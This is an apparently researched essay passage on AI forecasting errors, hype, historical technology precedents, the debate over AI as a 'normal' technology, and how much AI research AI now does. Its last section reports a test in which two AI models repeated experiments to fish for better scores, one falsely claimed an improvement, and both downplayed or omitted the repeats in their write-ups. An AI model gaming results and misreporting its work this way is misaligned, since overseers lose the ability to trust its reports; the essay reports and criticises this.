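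Hinton has corrected himself twice. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He still thought he had been right about the direction and wrong only about the timing. A year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he admitted that he had misunderstood the job and had not realised that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had chosen work in which he only read scans. Hinton now calls the forecast "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He also predicts that AI will replace call-centre workers, since he thinks people will not make many more calls just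 because calls are cheaper to answer.

Some critics treat Hinton's mistake as a reason to ignore all forecasts of harm from AI. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, argues that if Hinton could be so wrong about a neighbouring field, politicians should not regulate AI on the basis of even less knowledge. But people who don't know how an industry works can underestimate a change as easily as exaggerate it. Some of the obstacles that protected radiologists are also rules, which could change. The head of New York's public hospitals says he could already replace many radiologists with AI, though AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. Most of Mousa's evidence also concerns software that looks for one condition at a time, and more general models could remove that limit.

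### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from AI experts, the general public, the leaders of AI companies, Todd himself, and "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

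| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
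| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The task lengths in the third row are how long a skilled person would need. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd made higher forecasts than most people for the first two rows, but AI had exceeded both forecasts by the end of that year.

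Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results both came in 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

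Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed it would partly slow down again. He also misread how test scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Scores can't keep multiplying as they near 100 percent, so the S-shaped curve from chess ratings is a better guide there. Suppose the odds that an AI system solves a typical problem rise tenfold every year. A score of 1 percent then rises to 9, 50 and 91 percent over three years. A forecaster who expected the first year's 8-point gain to repeat would predict 17 percent for the second year instead of 50.

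The forecasts cover only eighteen months, and their questions are not independent. Faster progress in the underlying models raises scores in both mathematics and programming, and probably revenue too. The many underestimates are therefore closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones, as were the fifteen early failures. If progress had stalled in 2025, most of these forecasts would have been too high.

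The result also depends on who made the forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, checked another set of predictions for the end of 2025 and found many of them close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a math test, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On a test of hacking skills, however, the forecasters expected 62 percent and AI reached 82. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 percent. But *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

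A list of famous predictions supports nearly the opposite conclusion to Todd's. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and people who make such predictions tend to promise more than careful forecasters do.

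Todd also judges company leaders more kindly than his own numbers warrant. He says readers would have done well to assume that anything a leader promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. A one-year delay matters little to most people, but if leaders' longer forecasts slip in the same proportion, something promised in five years could take fifteen.

Most of the questions Todd scored were about test results and revenue, and neither shows how much of a job AI can take over. CheXNet also beat doctors on a test, but radiologists are still in demand. Revenue is better evidence that people find AI useful, but customers may pay for it long before it changes how they work. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

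## How hype can hide the lessons of earlier episodes

Radiologists' long experience with mammogram software could have improved Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about their jobs, but he doesn't seem to have considered it. Some critics of hype think that people often neglect the past in this way and that hype is to blame. Their argument has four steps:

1. Earlier technologies left behind information that helps people judge new ones.
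2. People who hype a new technology present it as unprecedented.
3. Listeners who believe this set the information aside.
4. As a result, they judge the new technology less well.

The radiology case supports the first step, but it doesn't show that hype caused the neglect of precedents. Nobody was selling Hinton anything, and by his own account he misunderstood what radiologists do. Critics who blame hype have to explain how it makes people overlook precedents they would otherwise have used, and they have proposed several explanations.

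### The claim that nothing like this has happened before

In the early 2010s, companies such as Udacity and Coursera began offering university courses online to huge numbers of students. Jenson (2025), in *Hype is a Business Tool*, recalls that investors poured in money and enthusiasts expected a revolution in higher education. A few years later it was clear that very few students finished, and the companies turned to the more modest business of training certificates. Correspondence schools had struggled with dropouts for a century, so anyone who saw the new courses as correspondence courses with video would have asked from the start how many students finished. People who thought the courses were entirely new were more likely to ask about enrollment.

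Earlier computers attracted much of the excitement that now surrounds AI. *The Role of a New Machine* (Cohen, 2026) revisits Tracy Kidder's 1981 book about Data General, which built minicomputers. These were the size of a large refrigerator and cheap enough for firms that could not afford a mainframe. The engineers worked eighteen-hour days while large sums flowed into the industry and rivals poached staff. They worried that the Pentagon would use their machine for war, that it would put people out of work, and that computers might one day take over. Businesses adopted minicomputers widely, but most of their makers failed in the 1980s, and personal computers then replaced the machines.

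That precedent is useful to investors in AI companies but less useful for judging what AI can do. Cohen asks whether AI that helps accountants with their spreadsheets is more revolutionary than the change from paper spreadsheets to electronic ones. It probably isn't, but that is one of AI's more modest uses. The engineers' fear of intelligent machines was premature in 1981, but that is little evidence that the same fear is premature now.

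### Failures that drop out of memory

People see trains and electric lights every day but rarely see quadraphonic stereo or 3D television, two of the disappointments on Jenson's list. They therefore judge how often exciting technologies succeed largely from the ones that did, an error known as survivorship bias. Suppose 100 technologies cause great excitement and 20 of them succeed. If people remember 90 percent of the successes and 15 percent of the failures, they remember 18 successes and 12 failures. They would then put the success rate at 60 percent, three times the true rate.

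Success can also make people forget that a technology once disappointed them. In 1998 Jenson was working for Symbian, which made software for mobile phones. The industry expected an early system called WAP to put the web on every phone, although the first Siemens model had a two-line display. Customers soon gave up on WAP. Even the first iPhone, in 2007, was slow and had few apps, and by his account the market took off only with a much faster model two years later. Jenson says people forget the slump because phones eventually exceeded the original hype, and he calls this "collective amnesia".

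Histories of a field can leave out its failures. Around 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and his colleagues proposed a "Semantic Web", in which web pages would carry data that programs could interpret. Programs called software agents would use the data to carry out tasks for people. Research on the idea boomed for about a decade and then faded. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, call it a forgotten wave of AI. They collected sixteen illustrations of AI's ups and downs from papers, blogs and talks, and rescaled each to run from −10 for the deepest AI winter to +10 for the peak of an AI summer. The combined chart shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of the sixteen illustrations mentions the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom.

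The chart is good evidence that people who draw such histories leave the Semantic Web out, but it can't show how much the Semantic Web mattered. The sixteen illustrations may also have been copied from one another. The omission is partly due to how librarians and editors sort papers. The standard classification of computer science puts the Semantic Web under information systems, so a historian who looked only under artificial intelligence would miss it.

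The agents themselves are the more useful precedent. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that information companies that did not invest in them "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he co-wrote an article admitting that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen remark that perhaps the companies that did invest harmed themselves instead. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that AI agents would take over the logic inside business software and that existing applications would probably collapse.

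Pitkäranta and Hyvönen rightly say that the Semantic Web's disappointing results prove nothing about the new agents. The reasons for those results are more helpful. The Semantic Web relied on website owners to label their data for machines, and most had little to gain from doing so. Language models can read ordinary web pages, so that obstacle has largely gone. But an agent that books flights still needs airlines to let it use their websites, and someone still has to pay when it books the wrong flight.

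### The same work under different names

People find precedents partly by name, but researchers have repeatedly dropped and revived the name "artificial intelligence". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes it as a marketing term from the start. In the mid-1950s John McCarthy and his colleagues were seeking money for a summer project on a wide range of problems, and they needed a label that would appeal to funders and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. During the AI winters, researchers kept working on specific tasks, such as speech and image processing, often without calling the work AI.

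The historian Thomas Haigh describes the return of the label "AI" in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. In the 2010s most people who worked on neural networks called their field machine learning, and some disliked the label "AI" because they associated it with failed ideas. By 2021 the old name was back and more popular than ever. Haigh finds this remarkable because the computer industry usually invents new names to make old ideas exciting. He thinks "artificial intelligence" won because everyone knew it from films and novels. He writes that people warned that large language models will kill us all will ask how, but the same warning about AI is easier to picture because they have all seen a Terminator film.

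The changes of name could hide both failures and successes. An investor looking at a machine-learning company in 2015 might not have thought to read about the AI companies of the 1980s. Speech recognition and machine translation improved a great deal in years that the charts show as winter, so a sceptic who looked only at work called AI would have underestimated progress. Relabelling makes history harder for everyone to use, and it does not obviously help enthusiasts most.

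Bender also objects that using the name "AI" for chess engines, protein-folding programs and chatbots suggests that one machine can do all these things, when they are separate programs with different purposes. This was true of Deep Blue and most radiology software, but it is much less true of the language models of 2026, each of which can do many unrelated tasks.

### Why promises run ahead of results

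Around 2000 some sociologists began to study technological promises as a subject in their own right. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises give new science and technology much of their momentum, especially before anyone can demonstrate a product's value. Researchers in gene therapy, for instance, needed money for years before they could offer patients a treatment. Brown and Michael also point out that failed expectations have in some cases badly damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries.

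Their subtitle, *Retrospecting Prospects and Prospecting Retrospects*, suggests that people look back at what others once expected and use those recollections to argue about what to expect next. An entrepreneur who says "they laughed at the internet too" remembers the past, but he carefully chooses a part of it that helps him raise money.

The field's best-known introduction is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) quotes its description of expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future". The word "enactments" matters because people act on what they expect. If enough investors believe that a technology will work, they pay for the research that might make it work. An exaggerated promise can therefore help make itself come true.

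Most of these scholars also think early promises are usually too large. The Expectations Network's *About the network* describes early hype as often "vastly disproportionate" to the eventual outcome. Brown (2003) says much the same about biotechnology in *Hope Against Hype*. These are informed judgments from case studies, and most of the cases had already attracted attention because of their hype.

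Jenson says more bluntly that companies know their money will run out, so they promise as much as they can while investors are still interested. In his view, they make statements such as "most jobs will disappear" only to keep the money coming. A founder who is raising money also has no reason to mention WAP or the online courses that few students finished.

Companies do have this incentive, but we can't use it to identify false promises, because a company with an excellent product wants investors too. Jenson's own examples include Theranos, whose blood tests did not work, and Tesla, which went on to sell millions of electric cars. He also wrote in August 2025 that running language models cost far more than customers were paying. A year later, Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs. The sensible response to a seller's large claim is to look for evidence from a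 source with no financial stake in it.

Some promises are so distant that no such evidence can exist yet. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time. Its example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do every intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype is usually short-lived, because a product arrives and people find out what it does. With deep hype, nobody can check the promise yet, so attention and investment can continue for much longer. Venture capitalists are used to this kind of bet, since they fund companies that make no profit yet but might grow enormously. Vague promises also survive disappointment better than precise ones, because promoters can rename or redirect a technology that has no definite use. They have much less room to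 do so with a new kind of insulin.

If this is right, promises about AGI may never build up a record of failure for people to learn from, but many of them have dates. Haigh reports that in 2024 Sam Altman expected AGI within four or five years and Elon Musk within one or two. Musk's deadline is near, and anyone can check Altman's forecast in 2029, although people could still argue about the result because AGI has no agreed definition.

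The concept also has a logical problem. To call something deep hype, a critic must know that it promises too much, but by definition nobody can yet verify the promise. An engineer who said in 1830 that steam would eventually transform civilisation was right, even though the claim was distant, vague and uncheckable at the time. Belsunces Gonçalves deals with this problem by describing AGI as lacking technical feasibility. Experts disagreed about AGI's feasibility in 2025, and AI's results in 2026 have made that description considerably harder to defend.

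### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Critics can also spread hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's account of how powerful a technology is but describes that power as a danger. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta, the owner of Facebook. Doctorow says that Mark Zuckerberg has been selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning advertising that people can hardly resist. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds repeats that sales pitch. Such a critic is also unlikely to read the extensive research on how little most advertising changes what people buy.

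Brown had noticed something similar in biotechnology in 2003, when he wrote that inflated expectations also feed the fears of a technology's opponents.

Haigh applies Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to a one-sentence statement from 2023, in which hundreds of AI experts, many of them senior managers, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He thinks it reinforced the belief that AI matters more than anything else. It may well have, but a warning can be useful to a company and also true. Tobacco companies would have had no commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of smoking, so their warnings would have been unusually credible. Warnings from AI companies lack that advantage, so readers have to judge them on the evidence. Readers have to do the same with warnings from people who have no stake in the industry, and the label can make those people too easy to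 ignore.

In 2024 Vinsel went further. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who say they care about harm tend to study the latest hyped technologies, which hardly anyone uses yet, and neglect the ones that are hurting people now. This is good advice for researchers who want to help people soon, but it would have kept them away from AI until it was already in wide use, when rules and habits are harder to change. More than a billion people now use AI, so it is worth studying even by Vinsel's standard.

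### What happens when people forecast their own work

None of these accounts includes an experiment on whether people ignore relevant experience. Psychologists have run such experiments on smaller forecasts. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) examines why people expect to finish a task on time when they know similar tasks have run late.

The researchers first asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5. The researchers had also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half of the students finished by that date.

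In a later experiment, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about their plans, 7 percent were about past experience, 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and almost none were about past problems.

Buehler and colleagues then tried to make people use their past experience. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise to do within one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group recalled when they had finished similar work before predicting. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that could happen. A new set of students predicted when members of the first group would finish.

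| Who made the forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days |
| Students who linked past work to the forecast | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days |
| Observers forecasting for the first group | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 days |

Recalling the past made almost no difference. When students linked it to their forecasts, the optimistic bias disappeared, but the forecasts were no more accurate, because about as many students finished early as finished late. The observers, who thought about past experience much more often than the students did, were too pessimistic.

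The students' memories were also misleading. They said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise nearly four days before it. Anyone who assumed the past would repeat itself would have made a worse forecast than the students did.

*Backward planning*, a later paper, reviews research that found the same optimism in many kinds of personal, academic and office work. It also seems to affect large construction projects. Buehler and colleagues give the example of British Columbia, which joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway would reach the west coast by 1881. The railway was finished in 1885. They add that promoters may understate the time and cost on purpose to win approval. The findings should therefore apply fairly directly to an AI company's estimate of when its next data centre will open.

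The findings about students are harder to apply to forecasts about a whole technology. The students had done dozens of similar assignments, and the researchers told them which experiences to recall. AI forecasters have no comparable experience of industrial revolutions, and people disagree about which past technologies are similar to AI. Most AI forecasters are also observers, with no plan of their own to carry out. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, company leaders were slightly too optimistic and outsiders were much too pessimistic, which resembles the difference between the students and the observers. But there are other explanations for this pattern.

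The experiments also weaken the case against hype, because the students ignored their past even though nobody had hyped the computer exercise. Those who finished late tended to attribute it to something temporary and specific to that occasion, so they had little reason to expect to be late again. Hype may strengthen this habit, but people can believe that this time will be different without it.

The third group's procedure does suggest a way to use history. A manager who reads that factories took decades to benefit from electric motors will probably agree but leave her plan unchanged. She might take that history more seriously if she had to describe how her own firm could still be using AI for little more than drafting emails in 2036.

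### The hype cycle

Many executives learn about past technologies from a single graph, the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. The curve has five stages. A breakthrough triggers interest, which rises to a "peak of inflated expectations" and falls into a "trough of disillusionment". Interest then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and settles on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner tells clients that the method gives them a view of how a technology will evolve. Jenson believes that nearly every innovation has gone through this rise and fall.

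Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain that the curve is the sum of two others. One is a bell-shaped curve of excitement, and the other is an S-curve of how well the technology works. A simple version is

expectations = 100·e^(−(t − 3)²/4.5) + M / (1 + e^(−(t − b)))

where *t* is the year. Excitement peaks at 100 in year 3. *M* is how valuable the technology finally becomes, and *b* is the year in which it is halfway there. The table shows three technologies that cause exactly the same excitement.

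| Year | Matures late (M = 60, b = 9) | Matures early (M = 60, b = 4) | Never works (M = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 116 | 100 |
| 5 | 42 | 85 | 41 |
| 7 | 10 | 60 | 3 |
| 9 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 57 | 60 | 0 |

Only the technology that matures late follows Gartner's curve. The one that matures early has almost no trough, and the one that never works has no recovery. In year 5, the technology that will recover and the one that won't are almost level, at 42 and 41. The slump itself is therefore no evidence that a recovery is coming, though someone who already knew that the technology would follow the hype cycle could predict one. Promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain have often used Gartner's curve to reassure people that a crash was only the trough.

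Researchers who compared the model with real technologies found problems with it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009 on 46 energy technologies. They checked three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it) against the number of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended that it use an explicit mathematical model to measure where a technology stood. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the evidence did not fit the model consistently. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of a peak, a disappointment and a recovery, though not necessarily the cycle itself.

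Other studies have found the pattern. One, described by Shi and Herniman, examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels it covered. But the three fuels were studied in the same small country, so they are not independent cases. Shi and Herniman also note that researchers have measured hype using patents, news coverage and internet searches, which need not rise and fall together. A researcher with enough measures to choose from can probably find a peak and a trough for almost any technology.

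Excitement followed by disappointment is clearly common, but the evidence doesn't support a standard path that an executive could use to predict what will happen next. The graph can even hide the lessons of particular episodes. WAP, electric motors and software agents were slow to succeed for quite different reasons, but they all look alike when drawn as the same curve.

### People who remember the past and still misjudge the present

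People were still writing about earlier technologies in 2026, so it is wrong to say that hype generally makes people set the past aside. Investors could read about the Railway Mania and a Deutsche Bank study of 19 earlier technologies. Economists discussed electric motors and cash machines, and an Anthropic researcher's talk about horses was well known. Even people who think AI is unprecedented in importance often compare it with electricity or the industrial revolution.

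A more serious problem is that people can choose a precedent to suit a conclusion they have already reached. Someone who wants to reassure workers can tell the story of bank tellers and stop in 2010, when there were still plenty of tellers. Someone who wants to alarm workers can talk about handloom weavers and leave out the factory weavers. Neither has to say anything false, and people can make the same mistake in good faith. The railway investors of 1845 remembered that the doubters of the 1830s had been wrong, and relying on that memory helped to ruin them.

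Even well-known failures change as people retell them, and the changes can make the original forecaster sound a little more foolish. Jenson quotes a prediction that only ten American colleges would remain in fifty years, but in the passage he links to, the figure is ten institutions in the whole world. That prediction looks unlikely, but its deadline is decades away, so it has not yet failed. Haigh says that in 1960 Herbert Simon predicted general superhuman intelligence within a decade. Simon's forecast from that year was only that machines would match people, and it allowed twenty years.

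The last step of the argument, that hype makes people's judgments worse, also needs more care. If people simply believed promoters, forecasts made during a boom would usually be too high, but most of the forecasts Todd scored in the boom of 2025 and 2026 were too low. A defender of the argument could answer that hype had made people suspicious of everything, including well-supported claims. That is plausible, and it would still mean that hype had damaged their judgment. But people who think this way remember earlier hype and give it too much weight, rather than forgetting it.

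By 2003 gene therapy had run into serious and unforeseen problems, even with diseases caused by a single faulty gene, and it was a standard example of an inflated promise. In December 2023 American regulators approved two gene therapies for sickle-cell disease. Someone who dismissed the field as hype in 2003 would have been right for about a decade. After that, they would have had to notice that the reasons for the early failures no longer applied.

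Haigh's column contains a similar mistake, although few people know the history of AI better. He tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show in which a contestant does better by switching doors. He changed a word or two to make six new versions in which switching does not help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in every one. He concluded that it was faking its reasoning, and thought it unlikely that such a technology would be the best basis for real intelligence. About two years later, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Haigh begins the column with decades of disappointment in AI, but the better guide would have been the more recent history he also describes, in which machine learning had exceeded expectations in one application after another since the 2010s.

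## When a past technology is a fair guide to AI

Anyone can find one precedent that suits a conclusion, but it is harder to do this with all the cases in view.

| Case | Claim it tests | What happened | How long it took | What set the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engines | Capability | Engines overtook the best players | 40 years from Simon's forecast to Kasparov's defeat | Faster computers |
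| Farm horses | Work | Numbers fell by 88 percent | 39 years (1920–1959) | How many farm jobs a tractor could do, and how long horses lived |
| Power looms | Work | Handloom weavers' pay fell by 69 percent, while factory jobs grew | 24 years (1806–1830) for the fall in pay | An overcrowded trade, then better looms |
| Dial telephones | Work | The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent in each city | Minutes in one city, over 50 years nationwide | What it cost AT&T to convert an exchange |
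| Cash machines | Work | Teller jobs doubled, then fell by about 40 percent | 40 years of growth, then 15 of decline | Cheaper branches and looser banking rules, then online banking |
| Electric motors | Adoption | Factory productivity surged in the 1920s | About 40 years from the first power stations | New factory layouts, cheap power and dearer labour |
| British railways | Investment | Shares fell by 58 percent, but the trains kept running | 5 years (1845–1850) | Rival lines that cut each other's earnings |
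| Dot-coms | Investment | The Nasdaq fell by 78 percent, but internet use kept growing | 2½ years to fall, 15 from peak to recovery | Spending far ahead of paying customers |
| Radiology software | Capability and work | Software beat doctors on a narrow test, but the number of radiologists grew | 1 year for the test, no decline in jobs after 10 | Regulators, insurers and radiologists' other duties |

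Averaging these times would make no sense. Chess was the only case where the timing depended almost entirely on the quality of the machine, because nobody had to install or insure an engine before it could beat Kasparov. In the other cases, the timing also depended on things that an expert on the machine had no special reason to know about, such as immigration law or malpractice insurance.

### What makes a comparison hold

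A machine displaces workers suddenly only if it can take over nearly all of their tasks at about the same time, which is why street horses disappeared much faster than farm horses. Single-purpose programs such as Deep Blue are poor guides to language models, and the tractor is a better guide. A language model that drafts and codes well but makes too many mistakes to work unchecked is like an early tractor, whose owner still had to keep horses.

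Some buyers have to change more than others before they benefit from a new machine. A freelance translator can start using a chatbot today, but a hospital has to reorganise first, as a factory owner did in 1900 to make good use of electric motors.

Whether demand grows as costs fall depends on the product. Better looms added weaving jobs in the nineteenth century and helped eliminate them in the twentieth, when people already had enough cloth. Predicting how AI will affect accountants therefore requires knowledge of the market for tax returns as well as of AI.

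Some buyers use a human instead of a machine because they want to, and others because a rule requires it. Chess players have both kinds of protection, since audiences prefer people and tournaments exclude engines. Radiologists seem to depend more on rules, as many patients never meet the person who reads their scan. Rules may protect jobs for less time than preferences, which may last for generations, because a legislature can repeal a rule in one session.

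Finally, a technology might help improve itself. Computers come closest among past technologies, since engineers use each generation to design the next, but people have still done the research. If AI can do the research too, it may improve much faster than any machine in the table.

### The dispute over "normal" technology

Two publications from April 2025 have come to represent opposite views of whether AI will break the pattern of earlier technologies. In "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors described a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything.

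Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a "normal" technology includes serious disruption and harm, such as railway bubbles, the loss of farm jobs and the dangerous early years of coal mining, as the journalist Derek Thompson recounts. They mainly claim that a better AI model affects society only through a long chain of causes. They think benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, so institutions have many chances to shape them, even if AI begins to improve itself. They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that those about its social effects mostly got the direction of change wrong.

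Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They concluded that people adopt new methods slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, objects that these are the most cautious users and that the boldest ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products.

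The reply is convincing about AI companies but much less so about the economy. Only one company has to automate its research for self-improvement to begin, so it doesn't matter how slow everyone else is. But national productivity is an average, so in 1901 the few manufacturers who had rebuilt their factories around electric motors could not raise it much. AI Futures Project accepts that industries needing robots and refitted factories face more barriers, though it expects very capable AI to help remove them.

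Anthropic expects more from AI than most do, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it acknowledges that even self-improving AI could not find out in advance what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows. For most people, such bottlenecks would still determine how fast things change.

Later in 2025, members of both camps wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a more or less normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. None of them expected it before 2029. The three from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

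They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 and would not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. The prediction about science already looks doubtful after the mathematical results of 2026, although a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof.

The main remaining disagreement is about self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because AI will have to learn from the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of trials on roads. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so progress has been slow because today's AI learns little from each example, and that could improve. This is a fair point, although teenagers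 already have sixteen years' experience of the physical world when they start learning to drive.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Evidence about AI's role in AI research is therefore directly relevant to the dispute.

### How much of AI research AI now does

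Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic measured AI's part in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it from 0 to 5. At level 4, which Anthropic calls AI leading, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration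 with Claude, but none reached level 5, full autonomy.

The rise from under 1 percent in six months is probably more reliable than the 26 percent figure, because any leniency in the grading would have affected both months. But a company's own model grading the company's work is a weak measure. The index also does not show whether research is going faster.

Narayanan made that last objection soon after Anthropic published the chart. A year earlier, people had expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point and release software somewhat faster, but they still need people, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. He expects the same in AI research, where staff can hand AI any task they can specify but will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

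A simple limit supports his argument, at least for now. If AI takes over a share *p* of researchers' working time and does that work instantly, while everything else takes as long as before, then

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

With *p* at 26 percent, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. The limit is 2 at 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. The index counts tasks rather than hours, and Claude also speeds up work that people still lead, so Anthropic's true figure could be higher than 1.35. The formula still shows how both camps could be right at different times, because the gains are modest while the first half of the work is being automated but could become enormous as the last tenth is.

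### Can AI do a whole research project?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI could make a discovery from start to finish. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method.

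Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it also slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match it.

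This comparison is demanding because the human method was a published success, unlike most ideas that human researchers try. A fairer test would give a team of people the same budget and starting point without telling them about the method. The misleading write-ups may matter more than the low scores, since someone who has to check everything saves much less time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that AI agents can now make progress when success is easy to verify, but not yet on open-ended research questions.

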